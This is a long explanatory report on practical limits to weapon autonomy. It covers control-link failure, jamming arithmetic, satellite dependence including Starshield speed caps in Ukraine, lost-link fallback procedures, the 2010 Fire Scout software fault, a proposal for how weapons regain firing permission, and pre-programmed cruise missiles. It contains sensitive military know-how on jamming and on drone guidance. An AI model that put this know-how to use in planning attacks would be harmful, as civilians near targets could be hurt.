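# Practical limits on weapon autonomy: lost communications, pre-programmed operation and onboard sensing

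## What a weapon needs from a control link, a plan and its own sensors

An uncrewed weapon is an armed aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submersible with nobody on board. Some return after firing. Others, such as loitering munitions, wait in the air over an area, then dive into a target and explode. These weapons can be guided in only three ways. An operator can send instructions over a control link by radio, satellite, cable or, under water, sound. Planners can load instructions before launch, such as a route, target coordinates, a description of what to attack, and rules about when to turn back. Or the weapon's software can act on data that its own sensors collect along the way.

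A weapon's control link, plan and sensors all have practical limits, meaning things the weapon cannot do for technical reasons rather than because a rule forbids them. Jamming, which overwhelms a radio signal with noise, can cut the link. A plan becomes outdated as conditions change after it is written. Cameras perform badly in fog, and software can misread what they record. A limit that is severe for one part of an attack may hardly matter for another, so it helps to consider each part separately.

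### The tasks in an attack

The weapon has to navigate to the right area. Someone or something has to search that area, identify the objects in it, select one and engage it, meaning use force against it. There may be reason to abort at any time before impact. Afterwards, somebody needs to assess the damage.

Diplomats usually condense this list. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, names two "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reproduces the ICRC's definition, which counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting.

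Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reported that delegations at talks in Geneva disagreed about what "identify" means. Some took it to mean drawing up a target profile, such as the set of features that marks out a tank. Others took it to mean recognising an object that fits the profile. People normally draw up the profile long before launch, while recognition has to happen during the attack. The ICRC warned that a definition requiring the machine to draw up the profile would leave out many weapons that find and attack targets on their own.

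Who does each task depends on how the weapon works. With a remotely operated weapon, a person does the looking and the choosing through the control link. With a semi-autonomous one, a person picks the target and the machine does part of the rest, typically the flight there and the steering over the last stretch. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, can pick a target and attack it with no further human step. Official texts draw these lines in more exacting words, and real weapons often have modes that fall on both sides of them, but the rough division looks like this:

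| Task | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Operator steers, or enters a route and corrects it | Software follows a route that people entered | Software follows a route, or plans one within bounds that people set |
| Search | Operator watches the sensor picture | Software may flag objects for the operator to look at | Software scans the area |
| Identify | Operator | Operator, sometimes with a software suggestion | Software compares sensor data with stored target types |
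| Select | Operator | Operator | Software, within the target types and area that people set |
| Engage | Operator | Operator approves; software may steer the final approach | Software |
| Assess | Operator, or the crew of another aircraft | Operator, or the crew of another aircraft | People, if they have some other way to look |
| Abort | Operator, while the link works | Operator, while the link works | A supervisor, if there is a link; otherwise only preset rules |

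### One drone, three attacks

In a hypothetical case, a reconnaissance team sees a self-propelled gun, a piece of artillery on tracks, beside a barn. The nearest unit sends one expendable drone with a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, a radio and a warhead. The drone arrives half an hour after the sighting.

Suppose first that the link works. The drone flies most of the way along waypoints, which are coordinates the operator typed in. Most military systems reputed to navigate autonomously did no more than this when SIPRI examined them in 2017. Near the farm, the operator takes over and finds that the gun has moved forty metres, under some trees. She checks that it is a gun and not a combine harvester, decides to attack, and keeps watching as the drone descends, so that she may still have time to break off if someone walks out of the barn. The video ends at impact, so a second aircraft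 has to find out what the strike did. The only decision a person makes before launch is to send the drone to this farm, and the operator can still change it.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 models of loitering munition from public sources. According to manufacturers, operators of most existing models must authorise each strike, monitor the weapon over a two-way datalink and remain able to call off the attack. Public sources reveal little about how good this control is in practice, and Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting on some models may have made it more nominal than meaningful.

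Without a control link, the drone can follow a fixed route. Before launch, a planner enters the coordinates of the gun's reported position beside the barn, and the drone flies there and explodes. Its software doesn't search for, identify or select a target, because people did that half an hour earlier, when the reconnaissance team reported the gun and the planner chose it. Nobody can check the target again before the strike. If the gun has moved forty metres, the drone hits empty ground or the barn. If a family has returned to the farm, nobody can call off the attack. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. With a fixed route, people have to meet these requirements before launch, using information that is half an hour old when the drone strikes.

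*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, says the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the user does not know, at the moment of activation, the specific target or the time and place of the resulting force. The planner of the fixed-route strike does have a specific gun in mind and, as long as the navigation works, knows the place and very nearly the time, but can't be sure what will be standing at those coordinates when the drone gets there.

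In the third case the link is still dead, but the drone carries automatic target recognition, software that classifies objects in sensor data by target type. The planner enters an area on the map, a time window and a target type, here self-propelled guns, instead of the barn's coordinates. The drone flies a search pattern while the software compares camera images with stored examples. When an object matches closely enough, the drone attacks it.

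It may hit the gun beside the barn. It may also hit a different gun three kilometres away, which could be an equally lawful target, or a burnt-out wreck, or a gun parked against an occupied house. People decided on the type of target, the area, the time window and the launch. Nobody decided which vehicle to hit, or where in the area, or at what minute, and nobody checked the match or looked for bystanders. Boulanin and colleagues treat limits on target type, task, duration and area as one family of human control. They put supervision and the ability to intervene in another, and in this third attack there is none of that. (They also list controls on the surroundings, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians.)

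The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition for attacking air defences, is the usual real example. Bode and Watts write that it is widely considered capable of applying force based on sensor input alone once activated, but that it is unclear whether any military has fielded it in that mode.

The second and third attacks look the same from the control station, which launches the weapon and then has no further contact with it. So the absence of a link does not by itself make a weapon autonomous in the sense that worries people. In the fixed-route attack a person chose the specific gun, whereas in the recognition attack a person chose a type of gun and software chose which one to hit. The chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, made much the same distinction in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He contrasted a group of targets chosen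 by the personnel themselves, such as one particular formation, with a category or class within which the system works out which objects to attack. A weapon that selects targets from a class falls within the definition that his group was about to adopt, even though people wrote the description of the class.

In an in-between case that matters a great deal in practice, the operator finds the gun over a working link, marks it on the screen, and loses the link a few seconds before impact. Onboard software can then track the marked gun and steer the drone into it, which is called terminal guidance. The operator still chose the target, and she loses little beyond the chance to abort. The drone may use the same camera, and some of the same software, as the drone in the third attack uses to search a whole district.

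### Autonomy by task

Each of these drones could reach the farm without anybody steering it. They are all autonomous in that respect, but we can infer almost nothing from that about who chose the target. SIPRI defines autonomy as a machine's ability to execute a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. It applies the word to particular tasks and considers it "imprecise, if not meaningless" when applied to a weapon as a whole. A drone can take off, follow a route and land on its own and still need a person to choose what it hits.

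Figures from the same survey support this. SIPRI catalogued 381 systems, though the list is now nine years old and was never meant to be complete. At least 154 used some autonomy in targeting. In 50 of these, the software only advised a person, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage without a person's direct involvement, and most of those protected ships, ground installations or vehicles against incoming projectiles, where a person would react too late. For 31 more, mainly air defence systems, SIPRI could not tell whether they attacked on their own. The remaining 24 did surveillance and passed target information to someone else. "Uses autonomy in targeting" can therefore describe a system that only marks a suspicious shape on a screen or a gun that fires by itself.

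A weapon can be autonomous without being sophisticated. Autonomy in a physical machine always involves sensing, deciding and acting, but the deciding can be trivial. SIPRI's example is the landmine, which has no control link, one crude sensor and a plan with a single rule: detonate if the weight on it falls within a certain range. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the most widely shared definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input, includes landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar emissions. They think this makes the definition too broad for most purposes. These examples do show that the capability is decades old and was first used where targets were easy to recognize.

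Supervision is harder to classify because it can end in mid-flight. A common scheme distinguishes weapons that need a human command to attack ("human in the loop"), weapons that can attack alone while a person watches and can override them ("on the loop"), and weapons that nobody is in a position to stop ("out of the loop"). If the link to an on-the-loop weapon fails, the weapon can attack unsupervised unless it is programmed to hold fire or return home.

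Governments have started to argue task by task too. At the September 2026 session, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it did not read the agreed text as ruling out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. It also rejected any reading that would require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Few people would object to software that navigates, but self-protection is more likely to draw objections because it can involve firing at something. Authorising "mission parameters" beforehand could also mean approving either the fixed route to the barn or the search of the whole district.

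### A restraint or a motive

Policymakers need to decide whether rules on autonomous weapons should take account of what these weapons cannot do, given that these limitations change.

The main forum for such rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that prohibits or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. It works by consensus, so a single state can block the rest. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026, Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Two months later, the treaty's Review Conference gave the group until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to A News in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation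 despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The members disagree strongly. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions, while Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol to begin at once, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

One view is that practical limits already restrict weapon autonomy in some of the ways a rule would. A commander who cannot trust the software to tell a gun from a harvester will want a person to check the target, which requires a communications link. SIPRI's findings from 2017 fit this view well. Most target recognition software could then recognise only large, well-defined military objects such as tanks, aircraft and submarines, and false detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. The software could not establish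 whether there were civilians near the target. Weapons that relied on it were safe to use only in some places, regardless of what the law permitted.

The opposite view is that these limits are why militaries want more autonomy. If the link fails, the operator loses the weapon, or at least the attack, and the obvious remedy is to move the operator's tasks on board. The same SIPRI survey also supports this view. Among existing systems that navigated with little or no human supervision, it listed missiles and uncrewed combat systems meant to strike where communications are denied, and surveillance craft for places where communications are difficult, such as under water.

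The two views conflict less than they seem to, because each is based on a different limit. Weak target recognition is a reason to keep a person involved in the attack, but a jammed link removes that person. A force that faces both problems at once can call off the mission, settle for attacking a fixed point on the map, or improve the weapon's recognition. Only the last expands what the weapon can do alone, and some of that improvement can come from a software update that doesn't change how the drone looks.

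## How control links fail and what an uncrewed weapon does next

In the first attack on the gun beside the barn, the operator could correct the drone's course and break off because the drone received her commands and she received its video. Either signal can fail without the other. If only the commands stop getting through, she can still watch the video but can't steer the drone. If only the video fails, she can still order the drone to turn back but can't see what it is about to hit.

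### The radio horizon

Small drones mostly use radio frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so beyond a certain distance the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. Engineers call that distance the radio horizon. Over smooth ground it is roughly

$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2})$$

where *d* is in kilometres and *h₁* and *h₂* are the heights of the two antennas in metres. The formula comes from applying Pythagoras' theorem to a line that just grazes the Earth's surface. Pure geometry would give a constant of 3.57. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which stretches the distance by about 15 per cent.

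Suppose the operator's antenna stands on a 4-metre mast. A drone at 100 metres stays above the horizon out to about 49 kilometres. If it flies at 25 metres to avoid radar, the limit is 29 kilometres, and at one metre it is 12. A drone diving on a vehicle 30 kilometres away therefore loses contact with its operator about 28 metres above the ground, for the last second or so of the attack, even if the enemy does nothing to interfere. Hills, woods and buildings shorten these distances further.

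The usual way to extend a radio link past the horizon is to raise one of the antennas. Both sides in Ukraine fly relay drones to extend the range of other drones, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). If the transmitters are strong enough, a relay hovering at 400 metres can reach a drone at 25 metres up to about 100 kilometres away before the horizon blocks the signal. But the attack then depends on a second aircraft staying in the air.

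### Jamming near the target

A drone's receiver picks up the operator's signal and the jammer's noise together, and it can use the signal only while the noise stays below a certain level relative to it. In open space, the strength of any radio transmission falls with the square of the distance. The ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is therefore

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

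where *P* is the power that each transmitter sends towards the drone and *d* is its distance from the drone.

If an operator and a jammer of equal power are 10 kilometres apart, with the jammer next to the target, a drone halfway between them receives the operator's signal and the jammer's noise at equal strength. At 8 kilometres from the operator, the noise is 16 times stronger than the signal. At 9 kilometres it is 81 times stronger, and at 100 metres from the jammer, nearly 10,000 times. Directional antennas, more power, or a signal spread over many frequencies let the drone get closer before the link fails. But the noise still grows relative to the signal as the drone approaches the target, where the operator most wants to look for bystanders.

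Losing the control link is a serious problem for small drones because they rely so heavily on their operators. Matthew Corbett, an officer at the US Army's Cyber Institute, wrote in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that all but a few systems need a human for flight control, navigation, camera operation and guidance in the final approach. Jamming the link cuts off all four at once. Terminal guidance lets the drone handle the final approach without the operator, which largely explains its spread in Ukraine.

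### Satellite delay and outages

A satellite can relay signals beyond the horizon because it is high above both operator and weapon, but this adds a delay that depends on its orbit. Traditional communications satellites stay over one spot on the equator at an altitude of about 36,000 kilometres. A command sent up and back down travels at least 72,000 kilometres, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light, and the picture showing its effect takes just as long to return. The total is about half a second, not counting delays added by equipment. A car at 60 kilometres an hour moves eight metres in that time. An operator can easily plan a route over such a link, but steering a weapon into a moving vehicle is much harder.

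Low orbits remove most of the delay. SpaceX's satellite internet network, Starlink, has close to 10,000 satellites orbiting at a few hundred kilometres, and a signal takes a few thousandths of a second to travel up and back down. Few other networks are comparable. According to Meduza, Russia's existing satellites have too much lag and carry too little data to replace Starlink.

The satellite link may be the only way for an operator to see what is around an uncrewed boat. In RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), Sidharth Kaushal of the London defence institute explained that the antennas help sea drone operators guide the craft and view the video they use to classify targets. If the link fails, the boat no longer has a person to distinguish a warship from a ferry.

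A global Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift during a US Navy test off California and stopped operations for almost an hour, according to Navy documents that Jeans (2026) described for Reuters in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*. The outage showed the Navy how much it relied on this one network, even for boats that officials and manufacturers call autonomous. No enemy was present, and the fault was in a civilian service with millions of other users.

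Control links can also become unreliable while the network is still running. In tests in April 2025, controlling several boats and flying drones at once used so much data that Starlink struggled to hold a solid connection. A Navy safety report recorded "limitations under multiple-vehicle load" and also faulted radios and a network system from two other suppliers. In the weeks before the August outage, more tests had intermittent connections, for reasons that were not immediately clear. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk. That may be right for tests and patrols, but it is harder to accept for an attack that depends on an operator being able to call it off.

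### When the provider restricts the service

SpaceX can also decide where Starlink works, for whom, and at what speed. In 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region, Musk told a senior engineer to turn off coverage there, according to three informed sources in a Reuters investigation relayed by Ukrainska Pravda's *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (2025). At least a hundred terminals lost their connection. Drones stopped sending video, and artillery crews could no longer correct their fire.

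In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones packed with explosives lost their connection near the Crimean coast as they approached the Russian fleet. American news outlets, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, reported that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage there turned off. Isaacson later corrected his account to say that coverage there had not been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it (Snopes, 2023). The correction matters for judging Musk's role, but in both accounts the drones ended up without coverage and lost contact with their operators.

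Starlink doesn't work over Russia. Georgy Trishkin, a rocketry commentator quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*, said that drones relying on it switch to other communication methods at the border, including mobile phone networks accessed with Russian SIM cards.

Russian forces lost access to Starlink in February 2026. They had used smuggled terminals for years, and late in 2025 they began fitting them to cheap attack drones that could hunt moving targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. Meduza describes two countermeasures. The Ukrainian defence ministry and SpaceX set up a register of approved terminals and began to deactivate the rest. SpaceX also made terminals in Ukraine reboot if they moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour for two minutes. Unlike the register, the speed rule can't distinguish Ukrainian terminals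 from Russian ones, so it affects any terminal moving that fast. Ukraine had earlier applied a similar rule to mobile phones, disabling SIM cards that moved at high speed.

Many Ukrainian drones used Starshield, a separate SpaceX network for government and military customers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* that, from the night of 13 to 14 October 2026, moving terminals dropped out at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the vehicle and unit, and that nobody had warned the Ukrainian armed forces. One army corps lost its link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, long enough for a drone to travel between 300 and 670 metres. Flying more slowly would have kept the link but would have made the drones harder to launch and easier to shoot down, so the corps cancelled some missions. Another commander could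 no longer carry out one type of strike because his drones passed their data along a chain that ended in a single aircraft with a Starlink terminal.

The effect on air defence was worse, because Ukraine had begun using interceptor drones against jet-powered Russian drones that fly at about 400 kilometres an hour. An interceptor limited to 161 kilometres an hour falls behind them by about four kilometres every minute.

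Service at higher speeds returned on 24 October, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, but in mid-November President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the limit was back. Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy accuses SpaceX of restricting Starshield terminal speeds* reported that SpaceX called his claim false and said nothing had changed. Ukrainian accounts mostly agree on where the link failed. The defence minister said terminals malfunctioned at 161 kilometres an hour and above once they crossed the front line into occupied territory, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Міноборони працює з американською стороною для зняття обмежень швидкості Starshield*. Two military sources described the same pattern, with heavy losses of medium-range strike drones, in Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. All these sources have an interest in getting the limit lifted,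 but a fault that follows the front line looks much more like a setting than a breakdown.

Nobody has admitted to imposing the cap. Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits. Donald Trump denied ordering a limit, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the Pentagon hadn't ordered one either. But two US officials told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. Zelenskyy told the BBC in late November, "Technically SpaceX, politically - I don't know" (quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*). On 2 December, Vivdych (2026) reported in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that SpaceX had cited a technical issue to Kyiv and that NATO couldn't tell who had imposed the cap.

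Ukraine has looked for ways around the restrictions. A version of Starshield for aircraft has no speed limit but costs considerably more, and the French-owned OneWeb network can't yet replace Starshield for fast military drones, according to Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield*, which relays the Associated Press. The episode is awkward for anyone who wants to count on practical limits as a restraint, because a company or a foreign government could restrict another country's weapons overnight, over chosen territory, without touching them, and could presumably lift the restriction just as fast.

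### Links under water

Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, except at very low frequencies that carry hardly any data and need enormous transmitters. Submersibles therefore communicate by sound, which travels well in water but only at about 1,500 metres per second. At a range of 10 kilometres, sending a message and receiving a reply takes about 13 seconds.

Acoustic links also carry little data. Over several kilometres, they can reasonably be expected to carry a few thousand bits per second, whereas live video needs a million or more. At 5,000 bits per second, a small 50-kilobyte photograph takes 80 seconds to send. Echoes from the surface and the seabed blur the signal, passing ships add noise, and any transmission can reveal the sender's position.

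An operator can use such a link to order a submersible home or to receive a line of text about what its sonar has detected, but not to steer it by camera into a ship. The submersible could rise and raise an antenna, but it would lose the concealment that was the reason for going under water. Submersibles are normally out of contact, so their designers have to decide before launch most of what a drone pilot can decide in flight.

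### What a fibre-optic cable solves and what it costs

Navies have long steered torpedoes through a wire that unwinds behind them. Fibre-optic drones work in a similar way. The drone carries a spool of glass fibre, thinner than fishing line, and unwinds it in flight so that the cable rests on the ground instead of being dragged along. Pulses of light carry commands to the drone and video back to the operator.

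Radio noise doesn't enter the fiber-optic cable, so a jammer beside the target has no effect on the link. The cable also doesn't need line of sight, so the picture can stay sharp until impact even if the drone flies behind a building or below the radio horizon. The drone doesn't have to emit a radio signal that an enemy could detect.

The fibre limits the drone's range and mobility. A drone can go no further than its spool allows, and it has to lift the entire spool at take-off. Ordinary coated fibre weighs around 70 grams per kilometre, so twenty kilometres weigh about 1.4 kilograms before counting the spool. That is a lot for a small drone and leaves less for the battery and the warhead. Branches, wires and vehicles can snag or cut the line. Sharp turns and circling add to that risk, so the drone is bad at waiting over an area or doubling back. Corbett mentions pictures of treetops in contested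 parts of Ukraine littered with fibre from earlier flights.

A fibre-optic cable ties one drone to one control station. This works much better for a single attack on a target whose position the operator roughly knows than for a search of a whole district. If the fibre breaks, the drone loses its link as completely as if it had been jammed, so its software must also specify what the drone does in that case.

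### The lost-link procedure

A lost-link procedure is a state machine, meaning a short list of conditions a system can be in and the rules for moving between them. The details differ between weapons, but the general sequence is much the same.

While the link works, the control station sends regular messages even when the operator gives no orders. If no valid message arrives for a set time, the software moves from "linked" to "link in doubt". It must check for valid messages, not just a signal, because a jammed receiver still picks up radio energy. The weapon then waits, flying on or circling, since most interruptions are short. It may try to reconnect by changing frequency, switching from radio to satellite, or moving. In a scenario Corbett sketched, a reconnaissance drone that has found a target flies back to where jamming began, then on towards its operator until it regains contact and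 can report. If a second time limit runs out, the software starts a fallback action that people chose before launch.

The time limit for starting the fallback after a link is lost involves a compromise. A five-second limit would have triggered the fallback in every 10-to-20-second gap under the October speed cap in Ukraine. With a two-minute limit, a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would cover four kilometres without supervision before the fallback started.

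The fallback actions themselves each suit some situations and go wrong in others:

| Fallback | Where it makes sense | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold (circle, hover or drift) | Interruptions are short and the area is safe | The weapon uses up fuel, is easy to shoot down, and may stay inside the jammed area until it falls |
| Return to base | The vehicle is valuable and can still navigate | It may collide with other traffic, lead the enemy to the launch site, or bring a live warhead home |
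| Land or stop | The ground or water below is clear | People may be underneath; the enemy may capture the vehicle |
| Continue the route | The task is reconnaissance, or the target can't move | Nobody can correct for changes since launch |
| Destroy itself | The payload must not reach the enemy, and nobody is below | Debris or a failed fuse can injure people; a short dropout costs the whole vehicle |
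| Complete the attack | The operator has already picked the target and the link fails in the last seconds | Nobody can abort if a civilian appears or the software follows the wrong object |

Stopping is not always the safest response to a lost link. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robotics, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous, so the lowest-risk state depends on the task and the robot's body. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. During a Navy test off California, a software glitch stalled one boat, and another struck its side and vaulted over the deck, as Jeans reported from videos of the accident. A lost link did not cause that collision, but a boat that stops dead when its link fails poses the same hazard to everything behind it.

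Completing the attack is the most contentious fallback. It changes little if the operator has already chosen the target, but if she has only sent the drone to look around, software chooses the target. US policy makes roughly this distinction by requiring that a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact must not select new targets. In *Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army War College paper, Bell (2025) would permit only limited autonomous responses without communications, under strict conditions that people programmed in advance. Such a rule works only if the weapon follows its programming.

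### When the procedure itself fails

On 2 August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing about 1,400 kilograms, took off from Patuxent River in Maryland on a test flight. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes later, according to FlightGlobal. The Navy had programmed the aircraft to return to base if it lost contact, but it flew 23 miles north and northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby airfield.

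A Navy spokesman said of the Fire Scout's return program, "That did not happen as planned," in a statement to the *New York Times* quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. According to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010), the helicopter should have circled, but the Navy's own account is the better authority. Hennigan (2011) also recalled the episode in *NATO confirms helicopter drone crashed in Libya*, a *Los Angeles Times* report on the loss of another Fire Scout.

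The Navy blamed a "software logic flaw". According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently reached the aircraft just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, causing it to abandon the routine without returning to the operators' control. If so, remote control and the lost-link routine each worked as designed, and the fault was in the switch between them. Such a fault is hard to find in testing because it appears only when a message arrives within a very short interval. The aircraft automatically signalled to air traffic control that it had lost communications, so controllers could keep other traffic away.

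A year earlier, in September 2009, a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that carries missiles, lost contact over Afghanistan and failed to follow its safety protocols. Operators couldn't regain control, and a crewed American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border. The Register also mentions a border-patrol drone that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006 after an operator's error coincided with a loss of communications.

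These cases are old, and we can't use them to estimate how often lost-link procedures fail. Losing contact was already routine by 2010 and seldom had serious consequences, and aircraft that return as planned don't make the news. But the cases do show that a force deciding whether to launch an armed drone near a border or a city can't be certain the drone will return to base if it loses contact.

### How a weapon should regain its permissions

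Lost-link procedures deal mainly with the loss of contact. What happens when contact returns has received less attention, though the Fire Scout may have strayed off course because its software mishandled one late message. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, addressed this problem in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute.

He starts from what he calls the permission state, the set of actions that a weapon's software may carry out without new human input. A loitering munition might have permission to navigate, to track objects, and to attack certain targets inside an area that a commander has approved. Each permission rests on evidence, such as a reliable position, a steady view of the target or a live link. He argues, and most designers would agree, that the software should withdraw a permission if jamming, smoke or decoys spoil the evidence for it.

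If the software uses the same threshold to withdraw and restore permission to attack, a single good position fix can restore it. Under intermittent jamming, the weapon would then switch repeatedly between being allowed to fire and being barred from it, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. Thermostats avoid the same problem by turning the heating on at a slightly lower temperature than the one at which they turn it off, a gap engineers call hysteresis.

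Oktenli's remedy is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The weapon loses a permission as soon as a condition fails, and regains it only after sustained evidence, independent confirmation, new input from an operator, or some combination of these. The timeline below compares the two rules for an imaginary munition that needs a reliable position before it may attack. The 20-second wait is only an illustration, since he argues that the right rule depends on the weapon and the mission.

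| Time | Position data | If one good reading restores permission | If 20 seconds of good data restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Good | May attack | May attack |
| 5 s | Jammed | May only navigate and track | May only navigate and track |
| 12 s | Good | May attack | Navigate and track; count starts |
| 14 s | Jammed | Navigate and track | Navigate and track; count resets |
| 21 s | Good | May attack | Navigate and track; count starts |
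| 22 s | Jammed | Navigate and track | Navigate and track; count resets |
| 30 s | Good from here on | May attack | Navigate and track; count starts |
| 50 s | Still good | May attack | May attack |

Under the symmetrical rule, the munition may attack during two short windows, one of two seconds and then one of one second, using data that were unusable just before. An enemy who controls the jammer controls when those windows occur. The slower rule eliminates them, but it also prevents the munition from acting against its target until 20 seconds after the jamming stops.

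The proposal would also have developers list the evidence that must hold for each kind of action, so that lawyers and commanders could examine the list before the weapon enters service. A restored permission would be valid only for the evidence it was based on, so the weapon would need a new one if the target track, the position estimate or the software version changed before the shot. Testers would try to defeat the recovery rule by jamming and deceiving the weapon, while plotting what it is permitted to do over time. Oktenli argues that US policy already requires most of this, including tests against electronic attack, but doesn't yet require testers to measure how the weapon's permissions change over time.

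If poor evidence always disarms the weapon, an enemy could protect any place by jamming constantly with a strong enough jammer. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving the weapon fully armed doesn't defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have planners define in advance a minimum set of useful functions for a disarmed munition. It can still hold its track, move, relay data or fly to a waiting area, and it may keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree on them.

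The reply is convincing as an argument against the symmetrical rule, but jamming would still protect a gun crew, because the munition could watch them without being allowed to attack. The slow rule may even make that protection easier to maintain, since one burst of noise every 15 seconds would keep resetting a 20-second count. Oktenli warns that intermittent interference gives the enemy influence over when a weapon may fire. His own rule leaves the enemy some of that influence, though only to prevent attacks and no longer to prompt them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the weapon. Near a town, a missed attack is usually better than a mistaken one. For an interceptor defending a power station against an incoming drone, a 20-second wait may use up all the available time, and Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive system needs a different rule from a munition that operates near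 civilians.

New input from an operator is only one of the ways he lists for a weapon to regain permission to attack. A munition whose link stays dead could regain it using only its own sensors, without anyone knowing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* is stricter about robots in general, saying they should resume only once the problem is resolved and their authority has been renewed. For weapons, a strict version of that rule would bar attacks until a person is back in contact, so the sanctuary would last as long as the jamming did.

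There is also little evidence for the proposal. Oktenli's *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, an abstract written for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, lists 13 simulations and proposes physical validation of a related scheme. According to the abstract, no fielded system adjusts its authority in proportion to the quality of its evidence. The article itself reports no trials. Without trials, nobody knows how long a waiting period must be to defeat intermittent jamming, or how many legitimate attacks it would prevent.

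## Weapons that follow a fixed route to a fixed target

A weapon that follows a fixed route has no control link to lose. Militaries have attacked this way for decades with cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that carry a warhead to a target hundreds of kilometres away. One-way attack drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, do much the same job for far less money, though most fly much more slowly.

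These weapons can still miss, either because their estimate of their own position becomes inaccurate or because the target has changed since someone last observed it. Both problems get worse with time.

### What planners load before launch

The US Navy's Tomahawk is the best documented cruise missile. GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the version the Navy fired at Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Its computer stored a route, the target's location, and maps of selected stretches of ground along the way. According to FAS's *Cruise Missile Support Activity (CMSA)*, a 1997 page by the Federation of American Scientists, planners also chose the exact point to hit, the manoeuvre the missile would make as it struck, and the number of missiles to send. The planning took 24 to 80 hours if the maps and images already existed, and longer if they didn't.

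The missile corrected its course in flight, but it could not determine whether the target building was still in military use or who was standing outside. GAO concluded that, at the time, only crewed aircraft could successfully attack mobile targets such as tanks, because a cruise missile needed the target's location before launch.

The US Air Force had its own cruise missile, which B-52 bombers carried to within range. The crew could change its target as often as they liked on the way, and flights to Iraq averaged 16 hours. Once they released the missile, no one could communicate with it. Later Tomahawks have a satellite link that lets operators redirect them in flight.

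The older missiles worked well within these limits. The Navy tried to launch 297 Tomahawks in 1991, and 282 reached cruising flight. Studies for the US military found that the missiles hit their aim points almost as often as F-117A stealth aircraft did. The exact hit rate is uncertain because several weapons often struck the same target before anyone could assess the damage.

### How position error grows without satellite navigation

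A weapon can navigate without any outside signal by measuring its own motion, a method called inertial navigation. Accelerometers record changes in speed, gyroscopes record turns, and a computer combines these measurements to estimate how far the weapon has travelled and in which direction. Nobody can jam this system, but the instruments' errors add up, so the estimate becomes less accurate the longer the weapon travels.

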